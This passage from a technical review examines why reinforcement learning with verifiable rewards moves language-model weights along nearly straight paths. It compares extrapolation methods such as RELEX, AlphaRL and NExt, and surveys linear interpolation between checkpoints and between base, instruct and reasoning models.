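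The theorem also doesn't explain why SFT should differ. SFT on the model's own correct answers would first move exactly in the direction of v. Under the same lazy assumption, each example's gradient stays within κ‖δ‖ of its starting value, so the average gradient of SFT on any fixed examples does too. For starting gradients of equal length, GRPO's bound is at least four times as loose, because σ is never more than 0.5. These bounds give no reason to expect RLVR's path to be straighter than SFT's at the same distance, although upper bounds don't show which path bends more.

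The bound also grows with displacement, so the theorem guarantees a nearly fixed direction only while the weights stay close to their starting values. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that small updates aren't the cause. The two are compatible if all the RLVR runs, even those at the higher learning rate, stayed within the range where gradients barely change. In that case, the learning-rate test shows that this range extends at least as far as those runs moved, and the explanation still depends on short displacements.

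The test on weights that changed by more than 5% is weaker still. It compares each weight's movement with that weight's size, whereas the theorem concerns the whole displacement. A weight of 0.001 reaches the 5% threshold after moving only 0.00005, which takes AdamW about 50 steps in one direction at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

The idea that noise acts as a filter has a more basic problem. On a quadratic loss, plain SGD with noise that averages to zero follows, on average, the same path as it would without noise, so the noise adds jitter but doesn't remove the bend. AdamW can filter somewhat, because it takes smaller average steps on weights with noisier gradients, but Wang and colleagues' SGD run was nearly as linear without this effect.

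Their main evidence comes from adding noise to SFT. The most direct test would have been to reduce the noise in RLVR, but that needed a tree search that they thought would take too much compute. In one version of the SFT experiment, they reversed the sign of each token's loss with some probability, which trains the model away from the correct token. In the other, they reversed the sign for a whole example and also cut it off at a random point. The median R² rose from 0.426 to 0.582 with token noise and to 0.568 with whole-example noise, but it fell again beyond a certain amount of noise.

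The main RLVR run had a median of 0.845, so token noise closed 37% of the gap and whole-example noise closed 34%. Both effects are too large to dismiss, but most of the gap remained in each case.

Reversing signs also slows learning, which could explain both the rise in R² and its later fall without any filtering. If a quarter of the tokens have the wrong sign, the average gradient is half as large, so a run that would have finished most of its learning early spreads it over more steps. The straight run with a fast start described earlier has an R² of 0.48, but at half the speed it would have 0.74. As the share of reversed tokens approaches one half, the drift disappears and R² should fall back towards the 0.44 of a driftless walk. Running SFT at a lower learning rate, with no added noise, would test this explanation.

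### Other explanations

Learning rate is the most obvious alternative explanation. The RLVR runs used a constant rate, while SFT rates usually decay, but a linear decay barely lowers a straight run's R². The size of the rate matters far more than its decay. At the rates Wang and colleagues used, one SFT step could move a weight about as far as 1,000 steps in the same direction in a typical RLVR run. Even the highest RLVR rate was 100 times lower than the SFT rate. The SFT run therefore had much more opportunity to leave the lazy regime, converge along its steep directions, and then fluctuate.

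Another possibility is that RLVR stays straight because it trains on the model's own answers, known as on-policy data. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) showed that such training tends to find solutions close to the starting model, as measured by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two models assign to outputs. In a simplified setting, they proved that policy-gradient training converges to the fully correct model with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model.

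They also tested which feature of reinforcement learning was responsible. Using chemistry questions and a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, they compared GRPO and a method that trains only on the model's own correct answers with two methods that used answers from elsewhere, one of which also learned from wrong answers. The two methods that used the model's own answers stayed closer to the starting model for the same accuracy, so learning from wrong answers wasn't needed. In a further test, SFT on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's balance between learning and forgetting.

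Shenfeld and colleagues studied forgetting and did not measure whether paths were straight. Closeness in outputs doesn't guarantee a short path through weight space. In their small image-classification experiment, KL divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.34 to 0.58 for three measures of weight change. If closeness in outputs makes paths straight, SFT on a model's own correct answers should produce straight paths, with high R² values for linearity, even without reward noise. That result would count against Wang and colleagues' explanation.

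*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about crediting on-policy data. It notes that comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning usually change many things at once, which is also true of Wang and colleagues' comparison. In distillation experiments with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, it varied the source of the answers, the form of the loss and the learning rate separately, and found that the source was not necessarily central. One form of the loss worked well with answers from almost any source, while the other worked clearly better with the student's own answers.

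On-policy distillation could separate the two explanations. The student model writes its own answers, so the data are on-policy, but a teacher model scores every token, which gives a much less noisy signal than a single pass or fail. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has a suitable design because it starts distillation and RLVR from the same Qwen3-8B checkpoint and uses mathematics prompts from the same distribution. However, it measures which weights changed and how each matrix rotated, but not the route between checkpoints. If the distilled model's path were as straight as the RLVR path, noisy rewards would be unlikely to explain the straightness.

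The path would also stay straight if the reward signal faded slowly, and the GRPO formula gives some reason to expect that it does. In a model that chooses between one right and one wrong answer, with a single parameter controlling the probability p of the right one, the average GRPO gradient on that parameter has size √(p(1 − p)), while the SFT gradient has size 1 − p. As p rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the GRPO gradient goes from 0.4 up to 0.5 and back to 0.4, while the SFT gradient falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The GRPO gradient is therefore almost the same size for every prompt of moderate difficulty, so the mix of prompts contributing to the average gradient changes slowly.

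Wang and colleagues' standard run is consistent with this. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose only from 32% at step 200 to 38% at step 1,200, which would change √(p(1 − p)) by about 4%. This is only an indication, because these weren't the training problems and accuracy on individual problems may have changed much more than the average.

*When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) works out the effect of a constant signal. If the reward gradient g never changes, the displacement after T steps at learning rate η is −ηTg, which is straight and evenly paced. The study then adds a pull back towards a teacher with the same weights as the starting model. In its model, which has equal curvature in every direction, the displacement becomes

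−((1 − α)g/(αf))(1 − e^(−ηαfT)),

where α is the weight given to the teacher and f is the curvature of the pull. The path is still straight, but the run slows down and stops at a finite distance. The constant gradient is an assumption here, so the formula describes what such a signal would do and is no evidence that RLVR has one.

Wang and colleagues report that, at the end of a long run, the weights stop moving linearly near entropy collapse, when the model's answers lose most of their variety. One possible reason is that more prompts then have answers that all pass or all fail. Those prompts contribute no gradient, so the mixture of prompts behind the average gradient changes, and the path should turn. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the collapse causes the loss of linearity or results from it.

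## Whether early checkpoints predict later ones

The first 15–20% of an RLVR run is often enough to build a model that performs about as well as the fully trained one. But those early steps predict the full run's final weights poorly, and extending their direction too far can make the model worse than it was before training.

Extrapolation is a harder test than fitting, because a line can fit a driftless random walk well without predicting where the walk goes next. If extending the line fitted to a run improves the model, at least some of the run's movement was systematic. The systematic part can be small, because a model can perform well even when most of its weights are far from their predicted values.

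### Predicting weights and predicting performance

Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 0, and only the first affects its performance. Training raises the first weight by 1 every 100 steps, while the second wanders at random. At step 100 the weights are (1, 1). The two-point formula from the first section predicts the weights at step 400 by multiplying this displacement by β = (400 − 0)/(100 − 0) = 4, which gives (4, 4). The actual weights at step 400 are (4, −1).

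The prediction is off by 5 units. Predicting no change would have been off by only 4.1, the distance between the real run's start and end. Yet the predicted model performs exactly as well as the trained one, because performance depends only on the first weight, which is 4 in both.

Something similar happened when *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* predicted step 500 from the first 75 steps. If we treat the average length ratio (2.70) and cosine (0.35) from the earlier table as describing a single pair of vectors, the distance between the predicted and trained weights was

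√(1 + 2.70² − 2 × 2.70 × 0.35) = 2.5

times the length of the real displacement. The starting model was closer to the trained model than the prediction was, but the prediction matched the trained model's accuracy to within 0.1 percentage points.

### Extending the line between two checkpoints

The simplest methods need only two checkpoints. ExPO, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025 to speed up alignment training, starts from a partly trained model and moves it further from the starting model:

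θ̂ = θ(t₁) + α(θ(t₁) − θ(0)).

ExPO gives the same models as the two-point formula when the first checkpoint is at step 0 and β = 1 + α. The only difference is that ExPO sets the extrapolation distance directly, while the two-point formula calculates it from a target step.

In practice, Wang and colleagues also choose the distance directly. They recommend taking the first checkpoint 20–30% of the way through the available training, taking the second at the end, and tuning β on validation data. This makes the method a search along a line for the best model, which requires a useful direction but doesn't require the weights to move along it at a constant rate during training.

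Wang and colleagues varied the target step and found that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose and then fell. With checkpoints at steps 0 and 300, it peaked near a target of step 900, which corresponds to β = 3. They attribute the fall to errors in the estimated slope, which grow with β. Independent noise would grow by a factor of β in the extrapolated model but only by √β in a real run, so at step 900 the extrapolated model would contain 1.7 times as much noise as the real one. Even if the direction were measured perfectly, though, accuracy could fall because the model moved too far along it.

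They also extrapolated outputs instead of weights, by running two checkpoints side by side and extending the line between their logits, the scores that determine each token's probability. This method beat the standard run on all four benchmarks, with 44.6% against 41.9% on AIME 2024. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench it scored 19.8% against 17.9%, but elsewhere they report 27–29% for the standard run between steps 200 and 1,200. Unless the evaluations differed, the standard model in this comparison had already become worse at coding, and extrapolation recovered only a little of the loss.

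### Alternating real and extrapolated steps

To limit the errors of long jumps, Wang and colleagues alternate training with extrapolation. After m real steps, which take the weights from W(τ) to W(τ+m), each of the next n steps adds the average real step,

(W(τ+m) − W(τ))/m,

without calculating a gradient. Then real training resumes from the new position. With m = 20 and n = 100, each cycle multiplies the displacement of 20 real steps by 6.

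This schedule reached 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, while standard training needed 1,100, or 6.1 times as many. The difference was much smaller at a target of 40%. A schedule of 100 real and 100 extrapolated steps reached it after 900 real steps, and standard training needed 1.6 times as many.

Results depend heavily on the schedule. With a budget of 200 real steps, the 100/100 schedule reached 33.2%, compared with 31.7% for standard training. The 20/100 schedule reached 38% with slightly fewer real steps. At all four budgets tested, from 200 to 1,200 steps, alternation beat standard training on all three mathematics benchmarks, but it lost by about one point on LiveCodeBench at two of those budgets.

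The 180 real steps were spread over nine cycles, which totaled 1,080 steps including the extrapolated ones. Standard training took 1,100 steps to reach the same accuracy, so an extrapolated step helped about as much as a real one. This is good evidence that the useful part of the movement keeps a fairly steady direction and pace for 100 steps at a time.

However, alternation doesn't reduce accumulated noise compared with a single jump. If each real step adds independent noise of length 1, the nine enlarged stretches add 6 × √180 ≈ 80 in total, the same as a single jump from step 180 to step 1,080. Taking 1,080 real steps would add only √1,080 ≈ 33. Any advantage over a single jump must therefore come from the gradients computed after each jump, which can correct its errors and follow the useful direction if that direction changes.

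### Using accuracy instead of the step number

AlphaRL, the method that Cai and colleagues built on their regression between weights and accuracy, works as follows for each weight matrix:

1. Apply SVD to the displacement at each early checkpoint, and scale the leading output direction to the length of the whole displacement.
2. Fit a linear relationship between this scaled vector and the checkpoint's accuracy on MATH-500, expressed as a fraction of the fully trained model's accuracy.
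3. Calculate the vector that corresponds to a fraction of 1.
4. Combine it with the leading input direction to form a rank-1 update, and add this to the starting weights.

The second step uses the accuracy of the fully trained model, which someone trying to avoid full training wouldn't know. They would have to guess it, and the guess would determine how far the method extrapolates. The MATH-500 scores also aren't an independent test, because the method uses the same benchmark to choose the update.

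Using the first 40% of a DAPO run on Qwen3-8B-Base, AlphaRL raised the average over six benchmarks from 46.3% to 53.3%, close to the 53.4% from full training. It did less well with two other algorithms, closing 66% of the remaining gap to full training for GRPO and 47% for RLOO. Cai and colleagues' summary figure of over 96% of final performance is again a ratio of accuracies. Using the first 10% of training, AlphaRL closed between a third and just under half of the gap.

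### Fitting a line to many checkpoints

RELEX, the method in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, uses a checkpoint from every step of an early window. For each weight matrix, it takes three steps:

1. Use SVD to find the main direction v₁ of the displacements in the window and the run's position c(t) along it.
2. Fit a line c(t) = at + b.
3. Predict the weights at step T as W(0) + (aT + b)v₁.

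If c(t) rises steadily from 0.01 at step 25 to 0.03 at step 75, for example, extending the line to step 500 gives 0.20. The calculation takes little compute, but it needs the whole series of checkpoints. A hundred checkpoints of an 8-billion-weight model take up 1.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight.

The study compared RELEX with the other methods after 15% of training for the two smaller models and 20% for the largest. The table gives accuracy on MATH.

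| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.2% | 64.0% | 73.9% |
| Full RLVR, 500 steps | 71.5% | 85.5% | 88.5% |
| RELEX | 71.6% | 85.6% | 87.4% |
| Two-point, weights | 70.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| ExPO | 67.7% | 82.7% | 85.5% |
| AlphaRL | 67.3% | 80.7% | 85.0% |
| Two-point, outputs | 64.9% | 79.2% | 81.8% |

RELEX also did well on harder competition problems. Its average scores over MATH and five other benchmarks were 30.0%, 43.0% and 46.2%, compared with 28.4%, 42.3% and 47.1% for full training.

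The long extrapolation accounts for only a small part of the gain. With a 75-step window, RELEX's prediction of the 1.5-billion-weight model at step 100 scored 67.8%, achieving 84% of the improvement from full training. Extrapolating another 400 steps added 3.8 points for that model and 6.0 points for the 4-billion-weight model.

The choice of window also helped RELEX. The study tried windows of 50, 75, 100 and 125 steps, and its main results use the one with the highest accuracy at step 500 for each model. RELEX fell short of full training by an average of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.8 points across the four windows. These gaps are still small, and they are a better estimate of what to expect from a window chosen in advance.

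The two-point rows test the claim that outputs change in proportion to weights. If that were exactly true, extending the weights and extending the logits would produce the same model. On the 1.5-billion-weight model, where the study always chose the most probable next token, extending the weights scored 70.4% and extending the logits scored 64.9%. If both methods used the same checkpoints, outputs didn't change in proportion to weights over such a long extrapolation.

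### Whether RELEX removes noise

The study attributes RELEX's lead over the two-point method to denoising, because projecting onto one direction discards noisy movement in the others. But if noise accumulates like a random walk on top of steady drift, the last checkpoint alone gives the best estimate of the drift, because its displacement from the starting weights counts every step equally. RELEX's main direction gives early steps extra weight because they are part of every later displacement. Under this noise model, RELEX's direction from 75 steps is only about as accurate as the displacement after 60 steps.

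Projection could still help if much of the noise is temporary, with weights fluctuating around the path instead of drifting away from it. The differences between methods are small enough that chance may explain some of them. On the 1.5-billion-weight model at step 500, fitting a line to the raw weights gave 70.7%, keeping five directions gave 70.6%, and a neural network fitted to the coefficients gave 72.1%, all from the same training run.

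*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes a way to test a related claim during training. Every 10 steps, the test replaces each matrix's total change with its leading singular component, and GRPO continues from there. If the discarded components were only noise, the model should learn as well as in an ordinary run. This test limits the rank of each matrix's update, whereas RELEX limits the rank of the trajectory.

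### Where long extrapolations fail

The actual training runs in the RELEX study stopped at step 500, but the study extended its predictions to step 1,000. The table shows accuracy on MATH at step 1,000.

| Model | Starting model | 50-step window | 75-step window | 100-step window | 125-step window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 66.3% | 68.4% | 71.2% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 78.3% | 73.6% | 61.3% | 50.9% |
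| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 22.7% | 50.4% | 82.4% | 85.6% |

With a 50-step window, the 8-billion-weight model's accuracy fell to 22.7%, far below its level before any training. All three models did worse at step 1,000 than at step 500 with that window, although the abstract cites the extrapolation from 50 steps to 1,000 as an example of continued improvement. The two smaller models fell from 70.8% to 66.3% and from 84.1% to 78.3%.

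Noise could explain the 8-billion-weight model's results, since a longer window measures the drift more accurately and needs less extrapolation. But noise can't easily explain why the 4-billion-weight model got worse with longer windows. With a 125-step window, that model had already dropped from 83.7% at step 500 to 73.8% at step 750. The study suggests that the main direction isn't equally stable in every model.

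Another possibility is a growing side effect. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) extends the line between two coding models trained with verifiers of different strictness. It argues that extending the line is meaningful only if the models share a starting point and differ in one controlled respect. Two checkpoints of the same run differ in everything training changed between them, so extending the line exaggerates harmful changes along with useful ones. If a harmful change grew quickly between steps 75 and 125, the longer windows would include more of it.

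Predictions failed much sooner when a cubic polynomial replaced the line through c(t). With a 75-step window on the 1.5-billion-weight model, accuracy was 66.9% at step 100, 17.8% at step 200 and 0.2% at step 300. A cubic term grows by a factor of 19 between steps 75 and 200, so even a slight bend inside the window becomes a large one outside it.

A driftless random walk would produce the same kind of failure. Its coefficient flattens slightly towards the end of the window, like a quarter of a sine wave. If the coefficient is 1 at step 75, a cubic fitted to that curve predicts 0.8 at step 100, −5.3 at step 200 and −25 at step 300, so the predicted model soon moves rapidly in the wrong direction. The failure therefore shows only that a cubic is unreliable for extrapolating a slightly curved series, and is not evidence that the real path is straight.

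### Learned predictors

Attempts to predict weights long predate RLVR. In *Leap+Verify*, McEntire (2026) traces them back to a 1999 method based on Taylor series. Weight Nowcaster Networks (2023) use a trained network to predict what the weights will be after five more passes through the data, and NiNo (2025) improves on this by accounting for how the neurons connect. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) compares many runs by their predicted future accuracy to decide which to continue, and this doesn't require predicting their weights.

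Chen and colleagues developed NExt, a learned predictor for RLVR, after finding that straight lines poorly predicted the leading patterns of weight changes. NExt trains a LoRA adapter for 150 steps and saves a checkpoint every 10. For each weight matrix at each checkpoint, it calculates the change since the start and the change since the previous checkpoint, and keeps only the leading singular component of each. A small neural network learns to use these components to predict the change over the next 50 steps. NExt applies the network to the last checkpoint, multiplies the predicted change by 1.5, adds it to the weights, and then trains for another 100 steps.

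The total is 250 real steps instead of 400, or 37.5% fewer. The measured time for a 3-billion-weight model fell by the same proportion, from 18.7 hours to 11.7. The table shows accuracy averaged over five mathematics benchmarks for the two larger models and two for the smaller ones.

| Model | LoRA, 250 steps | LoRA, 400 steps | Full fine-tuning, 400 steps | NExt, 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
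| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 20.3% | 20.8% | 21.1% | 21.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 27.3% | 29.4% | 30.7% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.1% | 23.5% | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 25.8% | 27.0% | 27.7% | 28.3% |

NExt relies on extrapolation much less than RELEX does. Its jump covers the equivalent of about 75 steps, and the 100 real training steps that follow can correct errors. Immediately after the jump, the 1.5-billion-weight model scored 18.8%, below its result from 250 steps of ordinary LoRA training, while the 3-billion-weight model scored 29.1%, above its own LoRA result.

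Chen and colleagues also tested two linear methods with 250 real steps, AlphaRL and one that extrapolates all the weights. On the 7- and 14-billion-weight models, both did slightly worse than 250 steps of ordinary full fine-tuning. This is an important qualification to the RELEX results because it compares extrapolation with ordinary training for the same number of real steps.

Linear extrapolation seems to work less well when training from scratch than in RLVR. McEntire trained a randomly initialized 1.5-billion-weight network on text, extended the line between its last two checkpoints, and accepted a prediction only if it lowered the loss on held-out data. Even outside the most unstable phase, which made up 64% of checkpoints, only 37% of predictions 5 steps ahead and 6% of those 100 steps ahead passed. The comparison isn't exact, because the learning rate was up to 50 times higher than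 in typical RLVR and small errors can raise the loss without changing a benchmark score.

### A straight path or a wide range of useful distances

A predicted model could match the trained one because the path is straight, or because one early direction improves performance over a wide range of distances. Several results support the second explanation. With a 125-step window, RELEX's 1.5-billion-weight model scored 69.1% at step 200 and 71.6% at step 1,000, although its displacement grew about fivefold between those steps. With NExt, multiplying the predicted change by anything from 0.5 to 2.5 improved the model. When Cai and colleagues varied the length of a single leading component, accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. If many distances work about equally well, a good score doesn't show that the method predicted the right distance.

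The range isn't always wide, as the RELEX failures show. In another GRPO experiment, covered in a later section, accuracy fell just past the trained point. But even a narrow range would show only that distance matters along the early direction, not that the real run continued in that direction.

The most direct control would add only the later part of the run to the starting weights, which for the 1.5-billion-weight model is θ(500) − θ(75). The cosines in the RELEX study suggest that this later movement is nearly at right angles to the early displacement. If it also improved the starting model, the full run and the extrapolation would have reached similar performance through different weight changes. If it had no effect, the early direction would account for most of the useful change.

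Another control would test how well the model tolerates random changes to its trained weights, using changes as large as the error in RELEX's prediction. If accuracy hardly changed, matching the trained model's score would be very weak evidence that RELEX had predicted its weights accurately.

Extrapolation also needs a comparison with a moderately higher learning rate. If the average gradient stayed the same, 300 steps at three times the rate would move the model about as far as tripling the displacement of a 300-step run. Wang and colleagues argue that raising the rate amplifies noise, citing the fall in accuracy at ten times the usual rate. But their best single jump multiplied the displacement by only 3, so tripling the rate would be a fairer comparison. If that worked equally well, extrapolation might have succeeded only because the original learning rate was too low.

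Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models trained on mathematics. RELEX and NExt used only Qwen models, and Wang and colleagues extrapolated a DeepSeek-distilled Qwen model. Cai and colleagues also tested other model families and another task. Extrapolating from 40% of training, their method, AlphaRL, raised GLM-4-9B's score from 53.9% to 58.9%, compared with 60.0% after full training, and Llama 3 8B's from 51.5% to 56.8%, equal to full training. For a Qwen model learning a simple poker game, it raised the win rate from 43% to 59%, compared with 65% after full training. None of these experiments extrapolated a non-Qwen model trained on anything except mathematics.

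## What lies on the straight line between start and finish

The straight line between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version usually contains only working models. This supports the first section's claim about loss, but it is very weak evidence that training followed the line, because loss can fall steadily along a line that training never came near. A model from the middle of the line can also have the same loss as a real checkpoint but have learned quite different things.

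### Monotonic linear interpolation

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, trained seven networks from random starting weights and measured the loss at points along the straight line between each network's starting and final weights. In most cases the loss fell smoothly all the way. The line for a convolutional network had a low barrier near the start, and the line for one generative model crossed a region of high loss that training had gone around. They concluded that these tasks were "relatively easy to optimize", since a rough search along a single line would have been enough if its direction were known.

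Researchers now call this property monotonic linear interpolation. *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (Lucas, Bae and colleagues, 2021) defines it to mean that the loss L(θ_α) never rises as α goes from 0 to 1, where θ_α is the point a fraction α of the way along the straight line from start to finish. The paper measures violations by the largest rise in loss from any point on the line to a later one.

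As the weights move along the chord, the network's outputs trace a curve that ends at the target. If that curve turns by less than 90° in total, the squared error provably can't rise. To move away from the target, the outputs would have to head in a direction at least 90° away from it, then turn by at least 90° to get back. The condition concerns how the outputs respond to the change in weights, and a network in the lazy regime meets it easily because its outputs move almost in a straight line.

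Lucas and colleagues could also break the property at will, mainly with high learning rates, Adam, and batch normalization (which rescales a network's internal signals using averages over the batch). For image classifiers with batch normalization, the share of runs with a bump on the chord was:

| Learning rate | Plain SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 17% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 100% |
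| 1 | 83% | 100% |

All these networks reached a low training loss, so a bump doesn't mean that training was difficult. Bumps were more likely in networks whose weights had moved farther.

Distance doesn't reliably predict how the loss changes along the line. In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) trained the image classifier ResNet-18 at three fixed learning rates. The loss fell steadily along the straight line from the initial to the final weights at the highest and lowest rates, but not at the middle one, which gave the best test accuracy. When they varied the weight decay instead, the best network's loss stayed flat for most of the line and then dropped suddenly. They conclude that the curve's shape doesn't indicate how good the trained model is.

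When Vlaar and Frankle started from networks pretrained on a large image collection, the loss fell steadily along the whole straight line from start to finish, with no barriers. But those runs also began with a learning rate 100 times lower than in the runs from random weights, so the smaller steps may be part of the reason.

### Why a falling loss doesn't show that training followed the chord

Loss can fall all the way along the chord from the starting point to the minimum even when the training path bends, as the bowl-shaped loss from the section on curvature shows. On any such loss, the value a fraction α of the way along the chord is (1 − α)² times the starting value, so it always falls. But the run in that example set off at 79° to the chord and turned a sharp corner on the way.

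The same thing happens on losses that aren't bowl-shaped. Goodfellow and colleagues use the product network from the first section, with a loss of (1 − w₁w₂)². If training starts at (1, −0.9) and takes very small steps, w₁² − w₂² stays at 0.19, so the run follows a hyperbola through (0.44, 0) to (1.05, 0.95). Along the chord, w₁ barely changes and the loss falls steadily from 3.6 to 0. Near the halfway point, the run is 0.59 units from the chord, almost a third of the chord's length.

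Experiments on real networks support this. Lucas and colleagues measured the loss along straight lines to a trained network from 15 random starting points unrelated to its training. Where the loss fell steadily from the true starting point, it also fell steadily from the random ones. Training had never gone near those lines, so the steady fall comes from the region around the trained network, not from the route training took to reach it.

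*Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (Frankle, 2020) tests more directly whether a run stays on its chord. If it does, the line from any later checkpoint to the end is part of that chord and must be equally free of barriers. For two image classifiers, the original chord had almost no barriers, but the lines from later checkpoints had them from about step 16 of 62,560. For a larger network, ResNet-50, they appeared from about step 256 of 112,590. The runs had therefore left their chords almost immediately. The barriers disappeared again later in training.

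Repeating this test on a fine-tuning run requires only one intermediate checkpoint. A barrier would show that the checkpoint is off the straight line between start and finish, but finding none would prove little, because a flat region has no barriers in any direction.

With checkpoints, one can also measure the path's distance from the chord directly. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted this distance against progress along the chord, and warned that random walks in high dimensions all trace nearly the same curve. The curve is a semicircle. After t of T unit steps, a driftless walk has advanced t/√T along a chord of length √T and is √(t − t²/T) from the chord. At the halfway step, that distance is half the chord's length.

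If drift has accumulated to ρ times the noise by the end of the run, the halfway checkpoint lies 1/(2√(1 + ρ²)) of the chord's length from the chord. The line fits to individual weights suggested a ratio of about 2 for one RLVR run, which would put its middle checkpoint 22% of a chord length away. The cosines in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* resembled those of a driftless walk, which would put the middle checkpoint about 50% away. In either case, the real checkpoint is far from the interpolated model that would replace it. The question is whether that difference affects what the model does.

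### Plateaus and the order of learning

In some networks, models on the straight line between start and finish clearly behave differently from training checkpoints. Frankle evaluated 100 evenly spaced points on this line for ResNet-50 and found that the loss didn't fall until the very end. A model 99% of the way along the line still did no better than random guessing.

*Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (Wang et al., 2022) attributes such plateaus to the network's biases, the constants that each layer adds to its output. If the starting weights are small, then at a fraction α of the way along the line, each layer a signal passes through scales it by about α relative to the finish. A signal that passes through r layers therefore has about α^r of its final strength. The last layer's bias doesn't pass through any further layers, so it has α times its final strength.

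Suppose that in a trained 10-layer network, the signal favours the correct class by 10 and the last bias favours one particular class by 0.1. On the straight line, these become 10α¹⁰ and 0.1α. The bias is larger until α reaches 0.6, so the network assigns every image to the same class up to that point. With three layers, the plateau would end at α = 0.1. In experiments, deeper networks did have longer plateaus. Removing the biases greatly shortened the plateau in the error rate, but not the one in the loss.

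The favoured class is often the one that the network learned last in training. Once the network has learned a class, the bias for that class falls while the biases for the remaining classes rise. Xiang Wang and colleagues proved this for a simplified network and saw the same order in a small test with three classes of handwritten digits, although they note exceptions elsewhere. Along the straight line, the network can therefore get the last-learned class right before any other.

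Fine-tuning should produce much weaker plateaus because it starts from large, working weights. In a crude model, each of 28 layers multiplies its input by a number, and fine-tuning raises every number by the same percentage. With a 1.5% increase, 45% of the change in the output occurs in the first half of the chord, compared with only 26% for a 7.9% increase. These two increases match the relative weight changes of two pairs of language models discussed below. The crude model exaggerates the effect because it assumes that all the layers' changes reinforce one another, but it suggests that behaviour should change less evenly along longer chords.

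### From base model to instruct model

In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, Zhaohui Wang (2026) measured the loss at points on the straight line between base language models and their post-trained versions, most of which were instruct models, trained to follow instructions. The test text was about 12,000 tokens from Wikipedia articles. In one test, Wang interpolated a single transformer block, one of the stacked units that make up the network, and kept the rest of the post-trained model fixed. In the other, Wang interpolated all the blocks together. The table gives the largest rise in loss above that of the post-trained model, in nats. A rise of one nat means that the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of 2.7 on average.

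| Post-trained model | Worst single block | All blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruct | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruct | 2.76 | 2.68 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 6.52 | 7.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, code | 9.09 | 6.73 |

The first four models have no barrier. The last two went through continued pretraining, a long further stage of training on a large body of mathematical text or code, which moved their weights much farther. The average cosine similarity between their blocks and the base model's was about 0.5 for one and 0.7 for the other, compared with over 0.99 for the instruct models. Wang concludes that continued pretraining moves the weights out of the low-loss region around the base model.

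The large rises probably have a different cause. Wang describes the joint path as interpolating all the transformer blocks and doesn't mention the embeddings (which turn tokens into vectors), the final normalization or the output layer. If these kept their post-trained values, the path ended at a hybrid, with the base model's blocks between the post-trained model's input and output layers, rather than at the base model itself.

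The results for Llama-3.2-1B support the same conclusion. The loss rose from 3.22 nats at the instruct model to 5.91 at the supposed base model, equivalent to choosing among 369 equally likely tokens instead of 25. A working pretrained model of this size shouldn't be that bad at predicting Wikipedia text. Almost all of the rise also appeared when Wang replaced only the last block, next to the output layer.

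The Qwen figures are even harder to explain without a hybrid. All three experiments with the 1.5-billion-weight model used the same base model and text, so a complete path would end at the same loss each time. For the instruct model, the loss was slightly lower at the base end than at the instruct end. For the code model, the loss rose by 6.7 nats on the way to the base. If that rise continued to the end of the path, as Wang's description suggests, and the path ended at the complete base model, the code model's loss would be at least 6.7 nats lower than the base model's. A base model of this size has a loss of roughly 3 nats, so the code model's loss would be negative, which is impossible.

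A rise that peaks at one end isn't a loss barrier in any case, because a barrier is measured against the straight-line average of the two ends. Wang could settle the matter by measuring the complete base models' losses and then interpolating every weight. A barrier might still appear for the code and mathematics models, given how far their weights moved, but the present figures don't establish one. (The paper itself is inconsistent on this point. Its discussion leaves loss along the path to future work, although an earlier section reports it.)

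The flat results are more reliable, because all the blocks moved together without doing any harm. But post-training isn't meant to reduce loss on Wikipedia text. In the four flat cases, that loss was 0.04 to 0.09 nats higher at the instruct end than at the base end, so it rose in the direction of training. The experiment therefore shows an absence of barriers but doesn't test monotonic linear interpolation. A model halfway along could predict encyclopedia articles well and still be poor at following instructions. A better test would measure loss on held-out example responses for SFT and average reward on newly sampled answers for RLVR.

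### From instruct model to reasoning model

Researchers have studied behaviour more along a different line, between an instruct model and a reasoning model from the same family. In *The Thinking Spectrum*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) interpolated between the Instruct and Thinking versions of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion weights. The distance between the versions was 7.9% of the length of the weight vector for the smaller model and 3.8% for the larger one, compared with about 0.6% for two earlier pairs that other researchers had merged successfully.

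The interpolated models still worked. As the share of the Thinking model increased, answers generally became longer and accuracy on competition mathematics rose. Some mixtures were both more accurate and briefer than the Thinking model. But within certain ranges, a small change in the mixture produced a large change in behaviour, as one would expect from the crude model of 28 layers for a chord this long.

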